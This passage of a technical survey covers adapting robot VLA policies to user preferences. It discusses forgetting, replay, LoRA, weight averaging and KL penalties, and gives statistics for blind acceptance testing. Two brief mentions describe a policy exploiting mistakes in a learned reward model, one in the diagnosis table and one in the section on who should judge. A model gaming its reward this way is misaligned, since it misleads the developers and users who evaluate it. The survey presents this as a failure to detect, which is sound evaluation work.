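Fine-tuning can also make a policy ignore instructions. If every demonstration carries the same instruction, the words don't help predict the action, so training does nothing to keep the policy using them. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, tested this by fine-tuning π0.5 for a two-armed robot in several ways. The table shows how often the robot reached for the object named in the instruction, over 20 trials each.

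| Fine-tuning data | Picking up new objects | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 70% | 70% |
| 30 demonstrations with a green cube | 40% | 45% |
| 15 with a red cube and 15 with a green one, one cube in view | 45% | 55% |
| 15 with a red cube and 15 with a green one, both in view | 50% | 75% |

When both cubes are in view, the policy needs the instruction to tell which one to pick up. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish neighbouring rows reliably, but the pattern matters for preference data, which usually consist of many rollouts of one task under one instruction. Including other objects and instructions in the same scenes should help.

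### What the robot can lose

Fine-tuning a robot to hold a bag of chips by its edges can degrade its policy in three ways. Most obviously, the robot can lose the ability to do other tasks, such as putting plates in a rack. It can also lose robustness on the adapted task, holding the bag by its edges on the table used for training but squeezing it everywhere else. Or it can stop completing the original task, reaching carefully for the edges but never lifting the bag. A policy can pass a test for one of these losses and fail tests for the others, so developers need to check for all three.

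Yadav and colleagues measured the first two in simulation. They trained π0 on 117 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned all its weights separately on each of three new tasks, with about 45 demonstrations per task. During fine-tuning, they tested the policy on the new task in familiar scenes, on the new task with moved objects, added clutter or different backgrounds, and on 20 of the original tasks. The longer fine-tuning ran, the worse the policy did on the original tasks. Eventually it also got worse at the new task, even in familiar scenes. Its success rate stayed far lower in altered scenes than in familiar ones. Lowering the learning rate slowed the loss of old skills but gave worse results in altered scenes.

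Garg and colleagues found an even sharper loss. They first trained π0.5 on ten simulated two-armed tasks, such as opening a microwave and handing over a microphone, until it succeeded in 90.8% of trials. After they fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks, it stacked blocks with 93% success, but its average success rate on the ten earlier tasks fell to 16.6%, and it never succeeded on six of them.

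The damage can accumulate when a robot learns several tasks in turn. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) started with a diffusion policy that had an average success rate of 63.7% on eight tasks in the CALVIN simulator, such as moving a slider and switching on a light. They trained it on one task at a time using reinforcement learning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights. After all eight rounds, the average had dropped to 11.7%. Their own method, Dream to Remember (D2R), raised the average from 63.7% to 74.8% over the same sequence.

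### Why some large policies forget very little

Two papers from March 2026 appear to contradict these results. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on sequences of ten LIBERO tasks. On average, the models' success rate on a task changed by less than three percentage points as they learned later tasks, while the success rates of three smaller policies without pretraining fell by 13 to 25 points.

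However, this resistance depended on replay, which mixes stored data from earlier tasks into the training for each new one. Without replay, π0 lost 70 points on one set of tasks and GR00T lost 75. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, barely helped. The large models needed less replay than the small policies. With 2% of the old data, the large models lost about 10 to 20 points, while the small policies lost 40 to 50.

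The researchers also found that much of the lost skill was recoverable. When they retrained π0 on a forgotten task, it regained its peak success in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small transformer policy needed 33% to 187%. Fast recovery is useful if the developer still has the task's data and notices the loss, but it does not prevent the robot from failing in a user's home before it is retrained.

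Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting, even without replay, when they trained a large VLA on one task after another with LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from attempts made by its current version. They then removed one ingredient at a time. The held-out tasks in the table were never part of this training. The large policy started at 57% on the trained tasks and 52% on the held-out ones.

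| Training method | Trained tasks, final success | Average loss after learning a task | Held-out tasks, final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large policy, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| All weights instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |
| 12-million-parameter policy | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0.0% |

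The small policy's loss of 11.4 points understates the damage, because its score could not fall much further once training had ruined most of its skills.

On-policy reinforcement learning helps preserve general competence because it can strengthen only actions that the policy has tried, so behaviour moves away from the base policy gradually. Learning from demonstrations raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the base policy would almost never have done it. In experiments on language models and robot policies, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) found that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base policies, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. A developer could therefore get an early warning of forgetting from the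 new task's data, before testing any old tasks.

Tharwat and colleagues also combined LoRA with reinforcement learning, but each of their experiments lacked one of Hu and colleagues' three ingredients. This probably explains most of the disagreement between the collapse they observed and Hu and colleagues' results, although nobody has compared the two setups directly. In the first experiment, the CALVIN policy was not a large pretrained VLA and learned from only 150 demonstrations per task. The second experiment used π0 but trained it off-policy, reusing experience from earlier versions of the policy. With LoRA, performance on the tasks π0 could already do fell by 41.6 points.

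### From new tasks to preferences

Most of this evidence comes from teaching robots new tasks or making them succeed more often, so it is less informative about teaching a robot a different way to do a task it can already do. Tian and colleagues' single-task policies had no other skills to test, and Rho and colleagues did not test π0.5's other skills.

Preference alignment may cause less forgetting, because the pretrained policy can often already produce the preferred behaviour and so needs a smaller KL divergence to adopt it. If Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting grows with KL divergence also holds here, a robot that already holds objects by the edges in some rollouts should keep more of its other skills than one that has to learn a new grasp.

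Preference datasets are often even narrower than datasets for new tasks, with one instruction, one room and a few dozen rollouts. Some preference losses also reward the policy for fitting rejected examples less and less well, which can damage motions that those examples share with other behaviour. The forgetting measured after fine-tuning on new tasks is therefore a reason to test a personalised policy's other skills, but it doesn't predict how much the policy will forget.

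### Mixing in old data

The simplest remedy is to include some of the original training data in every batch, so that an update that damages an old skill also raises the loss. Yadav and colleagues found that this almost always helped the policy stay able to do its other tasks, but did not always help it do the new task in altered scenes.

The amount of replay data can be small. In the LIBERO replay experiments, 2% of a task's data was 100 recorded moments, about as many as a single demonstration contains. They were drawn at random from all the demonstrations, so they covered far more situations than one demonstration would.

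A bigger obstacle is that users of a commercial policy rarely have its training data. A developer who has the data must also choose how much to include. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and robot tests, each expensive for a model with billions of parameters. The policy forgets earlier skills if it gets too little old data, and learns what the user wants more slowly if it gets too much.

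### Rehearsing the policy's own rollouts

When the original data are unavailable, the base policy can generate a substitute. Garg and colleagues ran the unmodified policy on familiar tasks, recorded what the cameras saw and what the policy did, and added these recordings to the human demonstrations. The total loss was

L = L(human demonstrations) + λ · L(policy's own rollouts)

where λ sets the weight of the rehearsal. An equal mixture of the two worked best.

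On the ten simulated tasks, ten rollouts per task were enough to raise average success from 16.6% to 70.6%. The researchers kept both failed and successful rollouts.

| Training data | Ten earlier tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only | 16.6% | 93% |
| New demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts | 70.6% | 98% |
| New demonstrations and stored original data | 85.6% | 97% |

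Stored data still preserved the old skills better. But in this experiment, rehearsal also improved performance on the new tasks, perhaps because it kept the policy from overfitting to them.

On the real two-armed robot, the base policy moved towards the right objects but could not grasp anything, because the hardware differed from what it had trained on. Fine-tuning only on 30 human demonstrations of picking up cubes, just over two minutes of motion, taught the robot to grasp, but it stopped carrying objects to the requested container. Adding the policy's own pick-and-place rollouts to the training data preserved the carrying behaviour and raised success on those tasks from 0% to 55%, although every grasp in the rollouts had failed.

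Rehearsal also protected skills that appeared in neither dataset. Six people judged videos of the rehearsed policy and of a policy trained on human demonstrations of all the same tasks, without knowing which was which. The rehearsed policy attempted the requested motion in 82% of pushing trials, compared with 38% for the other policy. For pouring or turning an object over, the figures were 94% and 43%. Training on human demonstrations of more tasks can evidently still overwrite motions that rehearsing the policy's own behaviour would have preserved.

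Rehearsal can also preserve unwanted behavior. The real robot sometimes picked up an object again after placing it, because neither dataset showed what to do after the task was finished. In one test, adding poorly filtered rollouts gave worse results than using human demonstrations alone. Results also depend on how well the base policy works in the new setting. Changing the simulated head camera's view reduced the base policy's success on the ten tasks to 51.6%, and rehearsal then preserved only 36.0%, compared with 21.4% without it.

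When a policy is fine-tuned on a user's preference, most of the rehearsal data should come from tasks the preference doesn't affect. For example, if the user doesn't want the robot to squeeze bags of chips, rollouts of the base policy picking up chips would mostly show it squeezing the bag, and training on them would work against the preference. The instructions and cameras used for the rollouts should match those in the user's home. Collecting the rollouts takes robot time, and someone has to choose the instructions and remove any rollouts that look unsafe.

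### Low-rank updates

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many, so training can change the layer in far fewer ways. Removing BA restores the original layer exactly. A developer could therefore keep a separate BA for each user and load it only for relevant tasks.

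LoRA protects old skills much less reliably when the policy learns from demonstrations. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, LoRA raised success on the earlier tasks only from 16.6% to 28.0%, while success on the new tasks fell from 93% to 87%. Combining LoRA with stored original data gave 77% success on the new tasks, 20 points below full fine-tuning on the same data.

LoRA may protect the policy for some reason other than its low rank. Hu and colleagues increased the rank to 512, which made LoRA's average change to a layer about as complex as that of full fine-tuning. The policy still lost only 0.6 points on earlier tasks, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changed some layers far more than others, while LoRA spread its changes more evenly. The comparison used reinforcement learning, so the same ranks may not be safe when training on demonstrations. With flow-matching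 policies, Hu and colleagues often needed a lower rank.

Hancock and colleagues argue that LoRA works well only when the new data resemble the model's pretraining data. They studied the earlier stage of turning a vision-language model into a robot policy. Developers usually represent movements with tokens that the model almost never uses, or add a new network to produce them, and training with either approach can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Hancock and colleagues instead wrote the movements in ordinary words and numbers. After LoRA training, their model kept more than 85% of its performance on questions about images. By the same argument, LoRA should suit preference training on the policy's own rollouts better than training on demonstrations of unfamiliar motions.

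### Averaging old and new weights

Yadav and colleagues' method, RETAIN, fine-tunes the policy as usual and then averages the new weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ(base) + α · θ(fine-tuned)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.60 and α is 0.75, the final value is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. RETAIN therefore keeps three-quarters of the change in every weight. Stopping training early would not give the same result. Yadav and colleagues found that the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning, so training never passes through the average.

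RETAIN was tested on a real arm with two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting a plate in a rack. Other fine-tuning methods scored 70% to 80% in familiar scenes but averaged 30% to 50% when the objects, backgrounds or camera positions changed. In changed scenes, RETAIN scored close to 80% on the whiteboard and over 60% on the plates. It did as well as the base policy on 44 tests of other skills. These scores include partial credit, and each policy had only ten trials per scene.

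Averaging takes almost no computing time and does not slow the robot down. It worked even better when fine-tuning also included original training data. The developer needs access to the weights and has to choose α. Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one altered scene and kept the best value. If α is too small, the policy does not learn the task at all. In simulation, averaging only the language-model part worked about as well as averaging everything. The benefit in altered scenes grew with the amount of pretraining data, since a base policy with little general skill leaves little for averaging to preserve.

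Averaging can reduce learning where forgetting is not a problem. When Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with LoRA on one set of LIBERO tasks, mean success rose by 9 points with averaging and 24 points without it.

α could control how far the robot adapts to a preference. But averaging weights does not average behaviour, so α = 0.5 will not necessarily produce half the increase in edge grasps. A developer would have to count edge grasps and successes on other tasks again at each setting.

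### Steering without forgetting

DSRL keeps the base policy frozen, but the network that chooses its starting noise can still forget. Tharwat and colleagues measured this on eight LIBERO tasks that were new to π0. After the robot learned a task, its success on that task later fell by an average of 78 points. The network also lowered π0's success on tasks it could already do by 31 points.

D2R adds rehearsal to DSRL with the help of a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given action. While the steering network learns a new task, training also does the following:

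1. It takes a stored first image from an earlier task.
2. The world model imagines how the task would unfold under the previous steering network.
3. A KL penalty keeps the new steering network's choices of noise close to the old ones in these imagined situations.

For skills that need no steering, the reference is the standard noise the base policy normally starts from, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network proposes noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for each noise value is

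½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Shifting the mean to 0.5 costs 0.125, and shifting it to 1 costs 0.5.

Tharwat and colleagues also adapted the CALVIN policy to one task at a time, which is closer to what a single user might ask for. All the methods in the table trained inside the world model.

| Method | Success on the adapted task | Average change over all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.7% | 0 |
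| Fine-tuning all weights | 79.2% | −43.9 points |
| Fine-tuning all weights, with rehearsal | 78.0% | −12.7 points |
| DSRL | 81.8% | −5.3 points |
| D2R | 79.8% | +1.6 points |

All four methods improved the adapted task by similar amounts, but their effects on the other tasks were very different.

On the eight new LIBERO tasks, D2R raised average success from 10.4% to 74.9% while preserving π0's existing skills. It stored about 400 images and performed similarly to an alternative that stored whole rollouts, which needed about 59,000. Policies trained to imitate the world model's imagined versions of demonstrations succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for policies trained on the real demonstrations. The model's imagined rollouts were still accurate enough for rehearsal, which only requires images that roughly resemble the old tasks.

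D2R needs a world model, a policy whose starting noise the developer can set, and a reward for the new behaviour. A household with a few preferences may not need a single network that retains everything it learns. Separate steering networks for each task averaged 91.3% on the LIBERO sequence and could not interfere with each other, as long as the current task was known.

### What a KL penalty protects

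Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, call the usual KL penalty, based on KL(π ‖ base), the reverse penalty. The forward penalty swaps the two policies:

KL(base ‖ π) = Σ base(a) · log(base(a) / π(a))

Hu and colleagues call the usual one "forward", so readers should check the formula in each paper.

The reverse penalty is large when the adapted policy often does something the base policy almost never did, and the forward penalty is large when it abandons something the base policy often did. Suppose the base policy squeezes the bag in 80% of rollouts, holds the edges in nearly all the rest, and lifts it from below once in 10,000.

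| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezes fall to 1% and edge grasps rise to 99% | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| Lifts from below rise to 10%, and the rest keep their proportions | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On the chips task, the user wants the first change, which the forward penalty resists more strongly. The penalty can therefore work against the preference by preserving the squeeze. It is more useful on tasks where the user wants the robot to keep its full range of behaviour.

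The forward penalty is also closely related to rehearsal. It equals the imitation loss on the base policy's behaviour plus a term that does not depend on the adapted policy. Shan and colleagues therefore implement it by adding an imitation loss on the original dataset to a form of DPO. Mixing in old data and rehearsing the policy's own rollouts do much the same thing. Shan and colleagues argue that for diffusion policies the forward penalty is also better at preventing unfamiliar actions. The definitions alone suggest the opposite, as the second row shows, so any advantage must come from how training approximates the penalties.

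*Retaining by Doing* (2025) applies the same two directions to a different comparison, between the model being trained and the best possible model for the new task. Learning from examples minimises the forward divergence, and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse. In experiments with language models, learning from examples caused more forgetting, even though minimising the forward divergence pushes a model to cover every behaviour. A simplified analysis with bell curves may explain this result. Learning from examples can cause less forgetting if the original model has a single peak, but reinforcement learning is more robust if it has several. A robot policy that can grasp a bag in several ways is more like the case with several peaks.

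A penalty in either direction protects the policy's behavior only in situations where training computes it. Most preference methods, including FDPP, compute it on the task being adapted. This helps preserve the original goal of lifting the bag, but does not directly protect the robot's ability to handle plates. To protect that ability, the developer also has to compute the penalty on images and instructions from other tasks.

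Measuring the divergence is harder for flow-matching policies, because exact probabilities are expensive to compute. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derive a cheaper estimate from the directions that two policies predict while refining noise:

KL(π ‖ base) ≈ average over steps of [τ / (1 − τ)] · ‖v(π) − v(base)‖²

The formula gives the most weight to disagreements near the end of the refinement, where τ approaches 1. With five steps and a difference of 0.1 at each, the estimate is 0.013 for each number in the chunk. Römer and colleagues used the formula to detect when a policy is uncertain, but a developer could use it to track how far fine-tuning has moved a policy on each task.

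### Forgetting inside the reward model

A policy can also lose its original goal because fine-tuning has damaged the reward model. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic reward forgetting. It occurs when a developer takes a reward model that already scores a task correctly and fine-tunes it on a few preferences about style. The updated model fits those preferences but no longer gives sensible scores outside them, so a policy trained on it will learn the wrong behaviour even if the reinforcement learning works perfectly.

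Marta and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that could close a drawer. They fine-tuned its reward model on 200 comparisons that favoured approaching the drawer from the right. The new model gave high scores only to a narrow range of states and actions. A robot trained with it would avoid the left side, but might push the table instead of closing the drawer.

FLoRA freezes the original reward model and trains only a low-rank addition to it. The reward models had three hidden layers of 256 units. A matrix between two such layers contains 65,536 weights, while the rank-16 addition contains 8,192. Because it trains fewer weights, FLoRA is less likely to change the scores for the whole task when it learns from a few comparisons.

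In the simulations, FLoRA scored higher on the original goal than ordinary fine-tuning on all six tasks, but the results for style were mixed. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, fine-tuning followed the preferred style more closely, scoring −18 to FLoRA's −94 (higher is better). With 400 comparisons, FLoRA scored higher on both measures.

The researchers also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on a particular side. They compared FLoRA with SURF, the method that generates extra preference labels from a few original ones.

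| Following a person, 20 trials | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Nearly collided | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF completed the task slightly more often than FLoRA but came close to a collision four times as often, so judging by success rate alone would have favoured the less safe method. In a second real-world test, FLoRA made an arm push a drawer further and more slowly than the other methods did, as the preference required, but no method closed the drawer completely.

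These experiments used formulas to generate the preference labels and small networks as reward models, not large models that judge video. Marta and colleagues also tested only whether the robot could still do its original task. A reward model that can still score drawer-closing does not prevent the policy from losing unrelated skills, so the policy still needs rehearsal, averaging or another form of protection during training.

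## Testing that the policy fits the user and still does its other tasks

Before leaving an adapted policy in someone's home, a developer should run an acceptance test with four parts. The base policy has to go through the same test, since otherwise nobody can tell what the adaptation changed. For the robot that handles chips, the test could look like this:

| Part | What the robot does | What counts as a pass |
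|---|---|---|
| Fit in familiar scenes | Picks up the bag on the table used for training | The user approves of the grasp |
| Fit in changed scenes | Picks up other bags, on other tables, in other light | The user approves of the grasp |
| Success on the adapted task | The same rollouts as for the two fit scores | The bag leaves the table and stays in the gripper |
| Success on other tasks | Performs 20 fixed tasks, such as putting plates in a rack | The robot meets that task's written criterion |

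The changed scenes in the final test must not be ones that anybody used to choose a setting. Yadav and colleagues chose their averaging weight in one changed scene and kept two others for the final test. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* makes a similar recommendation in its 2026 reporting checklist, which lists trials used for adaptation separately from those that measure performance.

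A policy that performs well before adaptation may not perform well afterward. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked five VLAs before and after fine-tuning each on 100 demonstrations per task. The order changed substantially on all three types of robot used in both rankings, although the tasks also differed.

### Why one combined score misleads

Suppose one adapted policy scores 90%, 70%, 90% and 88% on the four parts of the test, and another scores 100%, 95%, 95% and 48%. Both average 84.5%, but the second now fails about half of its other tasks. Instead of relying on the average, a developer should set a minimum score for each part before the test starts.

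Each rollout also needs separate marks for fit and success. If the robot lifts the bag in 10 of 50 rollouts and holds it by the edges in all ten, it fits the user's preference in 100% of the completed rollouts but only 20% of all rollouts. In the RAPL hardware tests, the user marked each run only as good or bad. Readers therefore can't tell from the fork score of 0.5 whether, in the other runs, the robot gripped the fork the wrong way, dropped it from too high or failed to get it into the bowl.

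The minimum success rate should reflect how often the robot will do the task. A robot that holds the bag correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one of the next ten bags wrong. For a similar reason, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends reporting the probability that every trial in a series succeeds.

### Who should judge

The user should judge whether the policy fits their preferences. Videos are enough for a preference about grip. For speed or distance, the user should be in the room, because a robot that looks slow on a screen may feel fast when it approaches.

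An experimenter can judge task success if somebody has written the criterion in advance. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers present counted this as a failure and the third as a success. The paper recommends that the person who designs the behaviour write the criterion and somebody else apply it. Whoever recorded the demonstrations should not run the test either, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

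Software can apply a geometric criterion to every rollout at no cost to the user. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted a robot to push a bowl without touching the table, and expressed this as

always (contact > 100 → z > 0.25)

Here contact is the reading of a sensor on the arm and z is the gripper's height. The formula requires the gripper to be above the given height whenever the arm touches something. Software can also calculate the margin by which each rollout kept or broke the rule. Rollouts in which the arm touched the bowl had margins near zero, while those in which it missed the bowl had margins of about 80, so the policy that missed most often looked best. A rule about how a robot moves can favour one that does nothing, which is another reason to record success separately.

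In the PrefPI simulations, the same formula selected the preferred rollouts and measured the improvement, which was fair because the formula defined the preference. With a real user, a criterion such as height in centimetres only approximates what the person wants, so a developer should first compare it with the user's own marks on about 20 rollouts.

The reward model used to train the policy must not also be used to evaluate it. If the model scores bags near the window too highly, the policy may learn to drag the bag there, and its score from the same model will then rise greatly. The model may also be wrong about behaviour that the base policy never showed, which is why Rho and colleagues kept retraining the reward models in their comparison. A separate learned model can help assess task success, provided that a person has checked its outputs on the adapted policy's own rollouts.

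### Running the test blind

People who have spent an hour teaching a robot expect to see an improvement, so the user should not know which policy is running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a suitable procedure: for each starting arrangement, the robot runs every policy in random order before anyone changes the scene, and the operator doesn't know which policy is which. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) also separates running the robot from scoring the outcome. In a home, a program can choose the policy and keep the record. A user who sees an edge grasp may still guess that it came from the adapted policy, but blinding makes it harder to score borderline rollouts in that policy's favour.

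Interleaving trials of the policies also keeps changes in the room from distorting the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. A developer who tested a newly adapted policy after the reorganisation and compared it with the earlier 65% success rate would have blamed the adaptation for the effect of the reorganisation.

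Users can also compare the two policies directly. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran two unidentified policies back to back in the same scene, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which they preferred. The preferences captured differences that the scores missed, since evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently.

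If the user compares 20 pairs of rollouts with no ties, the adapted policy must win at least 15 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The user should also mark each rollout as acceptable or not, since a policy can win every comparison and still be unacceptable.

To check the user's consistency, the developer can show some of the same videos again on another day, mixed with new ones. If the user marks a fraction a of rollouts according to their real preference and errs at random on the rest, the two sets of marks should agree in a fraction

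a² + (1 − a)²

of cases. A user who is right 90% of the time agrees with themselves 82% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time does so 68% of the time. Inconsistent marks also shrink the measured improvement. With 90% accuracy, a rise in good grasps from 20% to 100% shows up as a rise from 26% to 90%. If the user's answers have all shifted in one direction, their taste may have changed, and the policy may now fit an outdated preference.

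### What 15 trials can show

A success rate from a few trials is only an estimate. If the robot succeeds in a fraction p of n trials, one good approximation to the 95% confidence interval is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Tian and colleagues tested each policy in 15 arrangements. The user approved of 12 cup grasps with RAPL (95% confidence interval about 55% to 93%) and 3 with the base policy (about 7% to 45%). The intervals don't overlap, and two equally good policies would differ this much in only about 0.3% of such tests.

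The same 15 trials are too few to rank two good methods. Hand-labelling scored 0.7 on the cup, which means 10 or 11 of the 15 grasps were approved. With 11, the interval would be 48% to 89%, almost the same as RAPL's.

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that one policy is better than the other. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so after s successes and f failures a policy's success rate follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The probability that the first policy is better is the probability that a draw from its distribution exceeds a draw from the second's. If the two policies succeed in 12 and 11 of 15 runs, the first has a 66% probability of being better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies this way, which succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, and found an 11% chance that the policy with the lower observed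 success rate was actually better.

Moletta and colleagues used the same approach to get their probabilities of 87% and 70% that RKO beats plain fine-tuning. They counted a run as a success if it scored at least 0.75, which discards information because a fold that scored 0.7 counts the same as one that never began. They compared the methods with only ten runs per policy and style, and seven successes in ten would give an interval of 40% to 89% for the success rate.

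Tests this small are common. *PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers on real-robot VLAs and lists about ten real trials per task for both OpenVLA and π0, without confidence intervals.

### Detecting a loss of competence

Developers usually hope for a large improvement in fit and worry about a modest fall in success, and a modest fall takes far more trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, each policy needs about

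n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials.

| True change in success | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | about 17 |
| 90% to 70% | about 59 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |

Running 200 trials of each of two policies takes almost seven hours if each trial takes a minute, including the reset. Rho and colleagues evaluated each round of their π0.5 simulations with 40 rollouts. With 40 rollouts of each policy, a test would miss a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% about three times out of four. Rho and colleagues repeated the training three times, which helps only if the runs behave similarly.

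Their measurements of the preference itself were much more precise. On the real arm, the standard deviation of the carrying height was initially about 2.9 cm, or 27% of the mean. An average over 50 rollouts is therefore accurate to within about 0.8 cm, and the first three rounds raised the average by 9.1 cm. Fifty rollouts are enough to show that the robot has learned the preference, but they give little information about whether it has become less reliable.

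A policy's success rate on its other tasks may have fallen after alignment even if a test finds no significant drop. If the original and aligned policies each succeed in 18 of 20 trials, their true success rates could still differ by about 21 percentage points in either direction. With 180 successes in 200 trials each, that margin shrinks to about six points. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss to tolerate, for example ten points, and accept the aligned policy only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

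For the other tasks, the 200 trials can consist of ten trials on each of 20 tasks. The total measures the average loss, but if the success rate on one task falls from 90% to 10%, the average drops by only four points. The developer should therefore also retest any task with five or fewer successes out of ten. If every task still has a true success rate of 90%, this rule will flag at least one in about 3% of tests. It will catch a task that has fallen to 30% about 95% of the time, and one that has fallen to 50% about 62% of the time. Simulation can supply many more trials, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends using it to screen policies, not to make the final judgment.

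Testing both policies from the same starting arrangements makes the comparison more sensitive, because some arrangements are hard for any policy. Suppose the base policy succeeds in 45 of 50 arrangements and the adapted policy in 37. A test that ignores the pairing gives about a 7% probability of a gap this large between equally good policies. But if the base policy alone succeeded in nine arrangements and the adapted policy alone in one, a test using only those ten arrangements gives a probability of about 2%.

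### Stopping early without fooling oneself

With an ordinary significance test, running 20 trials and adding more if the result is unclear increases the risk of a false alarm, because each extra look at the data is another chance for one. Looking five times at the 5% level raises the total risk to about 14%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The developer fixes the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and after each pair of trials the test indicates whether to stop. In a towel-folding comparison between policies that succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each policy instead of the 50 the researchers had run.

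Small differences are still hard to detect with sequential testing. When two VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, testing with STEP did not show which was better. The researchers calculated that if those were the true success rates, telling the policies apart would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit and other scores between 0 and 1, which could include a user's ratings. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates

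X ← X · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

where r_new and r_old are the two scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses from earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can stop and declare an improvement as soon as it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight straight pairs of a full score against zero are enough. If the scores are always 0.8 and 0.4, it takes 17 pairs. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

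Picking the best-scoring of several candidate versions also tends to overstate its fit. If five versions each have a true fit of 70% and get 15 trials each, the best score will average 83% through luck alone. The chosen version therefore needs fresh trials. For ranking all five, *AnyRank* (2026) offers a sequential method that divides the permitted error among the comparisons more efficiently than an equal split.

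### From symptoms to next steps

Notes on how each rollout failed are often more useful than the success totals. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar elsewhere, so the two policies need different repairs.

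| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls but fit doesn't improve | The preferred behaviour has become less likely, or the base policy never showed it | Check the error on preferred examples; add demonstrations |
| The learned reward rises but the user's marks don't | The policy exploits mistakes in the reward model | Get labels for new rollouts and retrain the reward model |
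| Fit is high in familiar scenes and low in changed ones | The policy or reward model has learned details of the scene | Collect feedback in more scenes; try averaging the weights |
| Fit improves but the adapted task fails more often | The policy has moved too far | Lower the guidance strength, raise the KL penalty or use an earlier version |
| Other tasks fail | Forgetting | Rehearse old tasks, or load the adapted weights only for this task |
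| The robot uses the new behaviour where nobody asked for it | The policy has begun to ignore instructions | Add other objects and instructions to the training data |
| Both policies do worse than last week | A camera, the lighting or the robot has changed | Restore the setup and test both again |
| The user contradicts earlier marks | The rollouts look too alike, or the preference is unclear or has changed | Allow "about the same" and ask for the preference in words |

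The developer should also decide before the test which results would justify returning to the base policy. One is a loss on other tasks that still exceeds the agreed limit after the developer has tried the remedies in the table. Another is that the user does not prefer the adapted policy in a blind comparison, since the adaptation then has no benefit to justify its risk.

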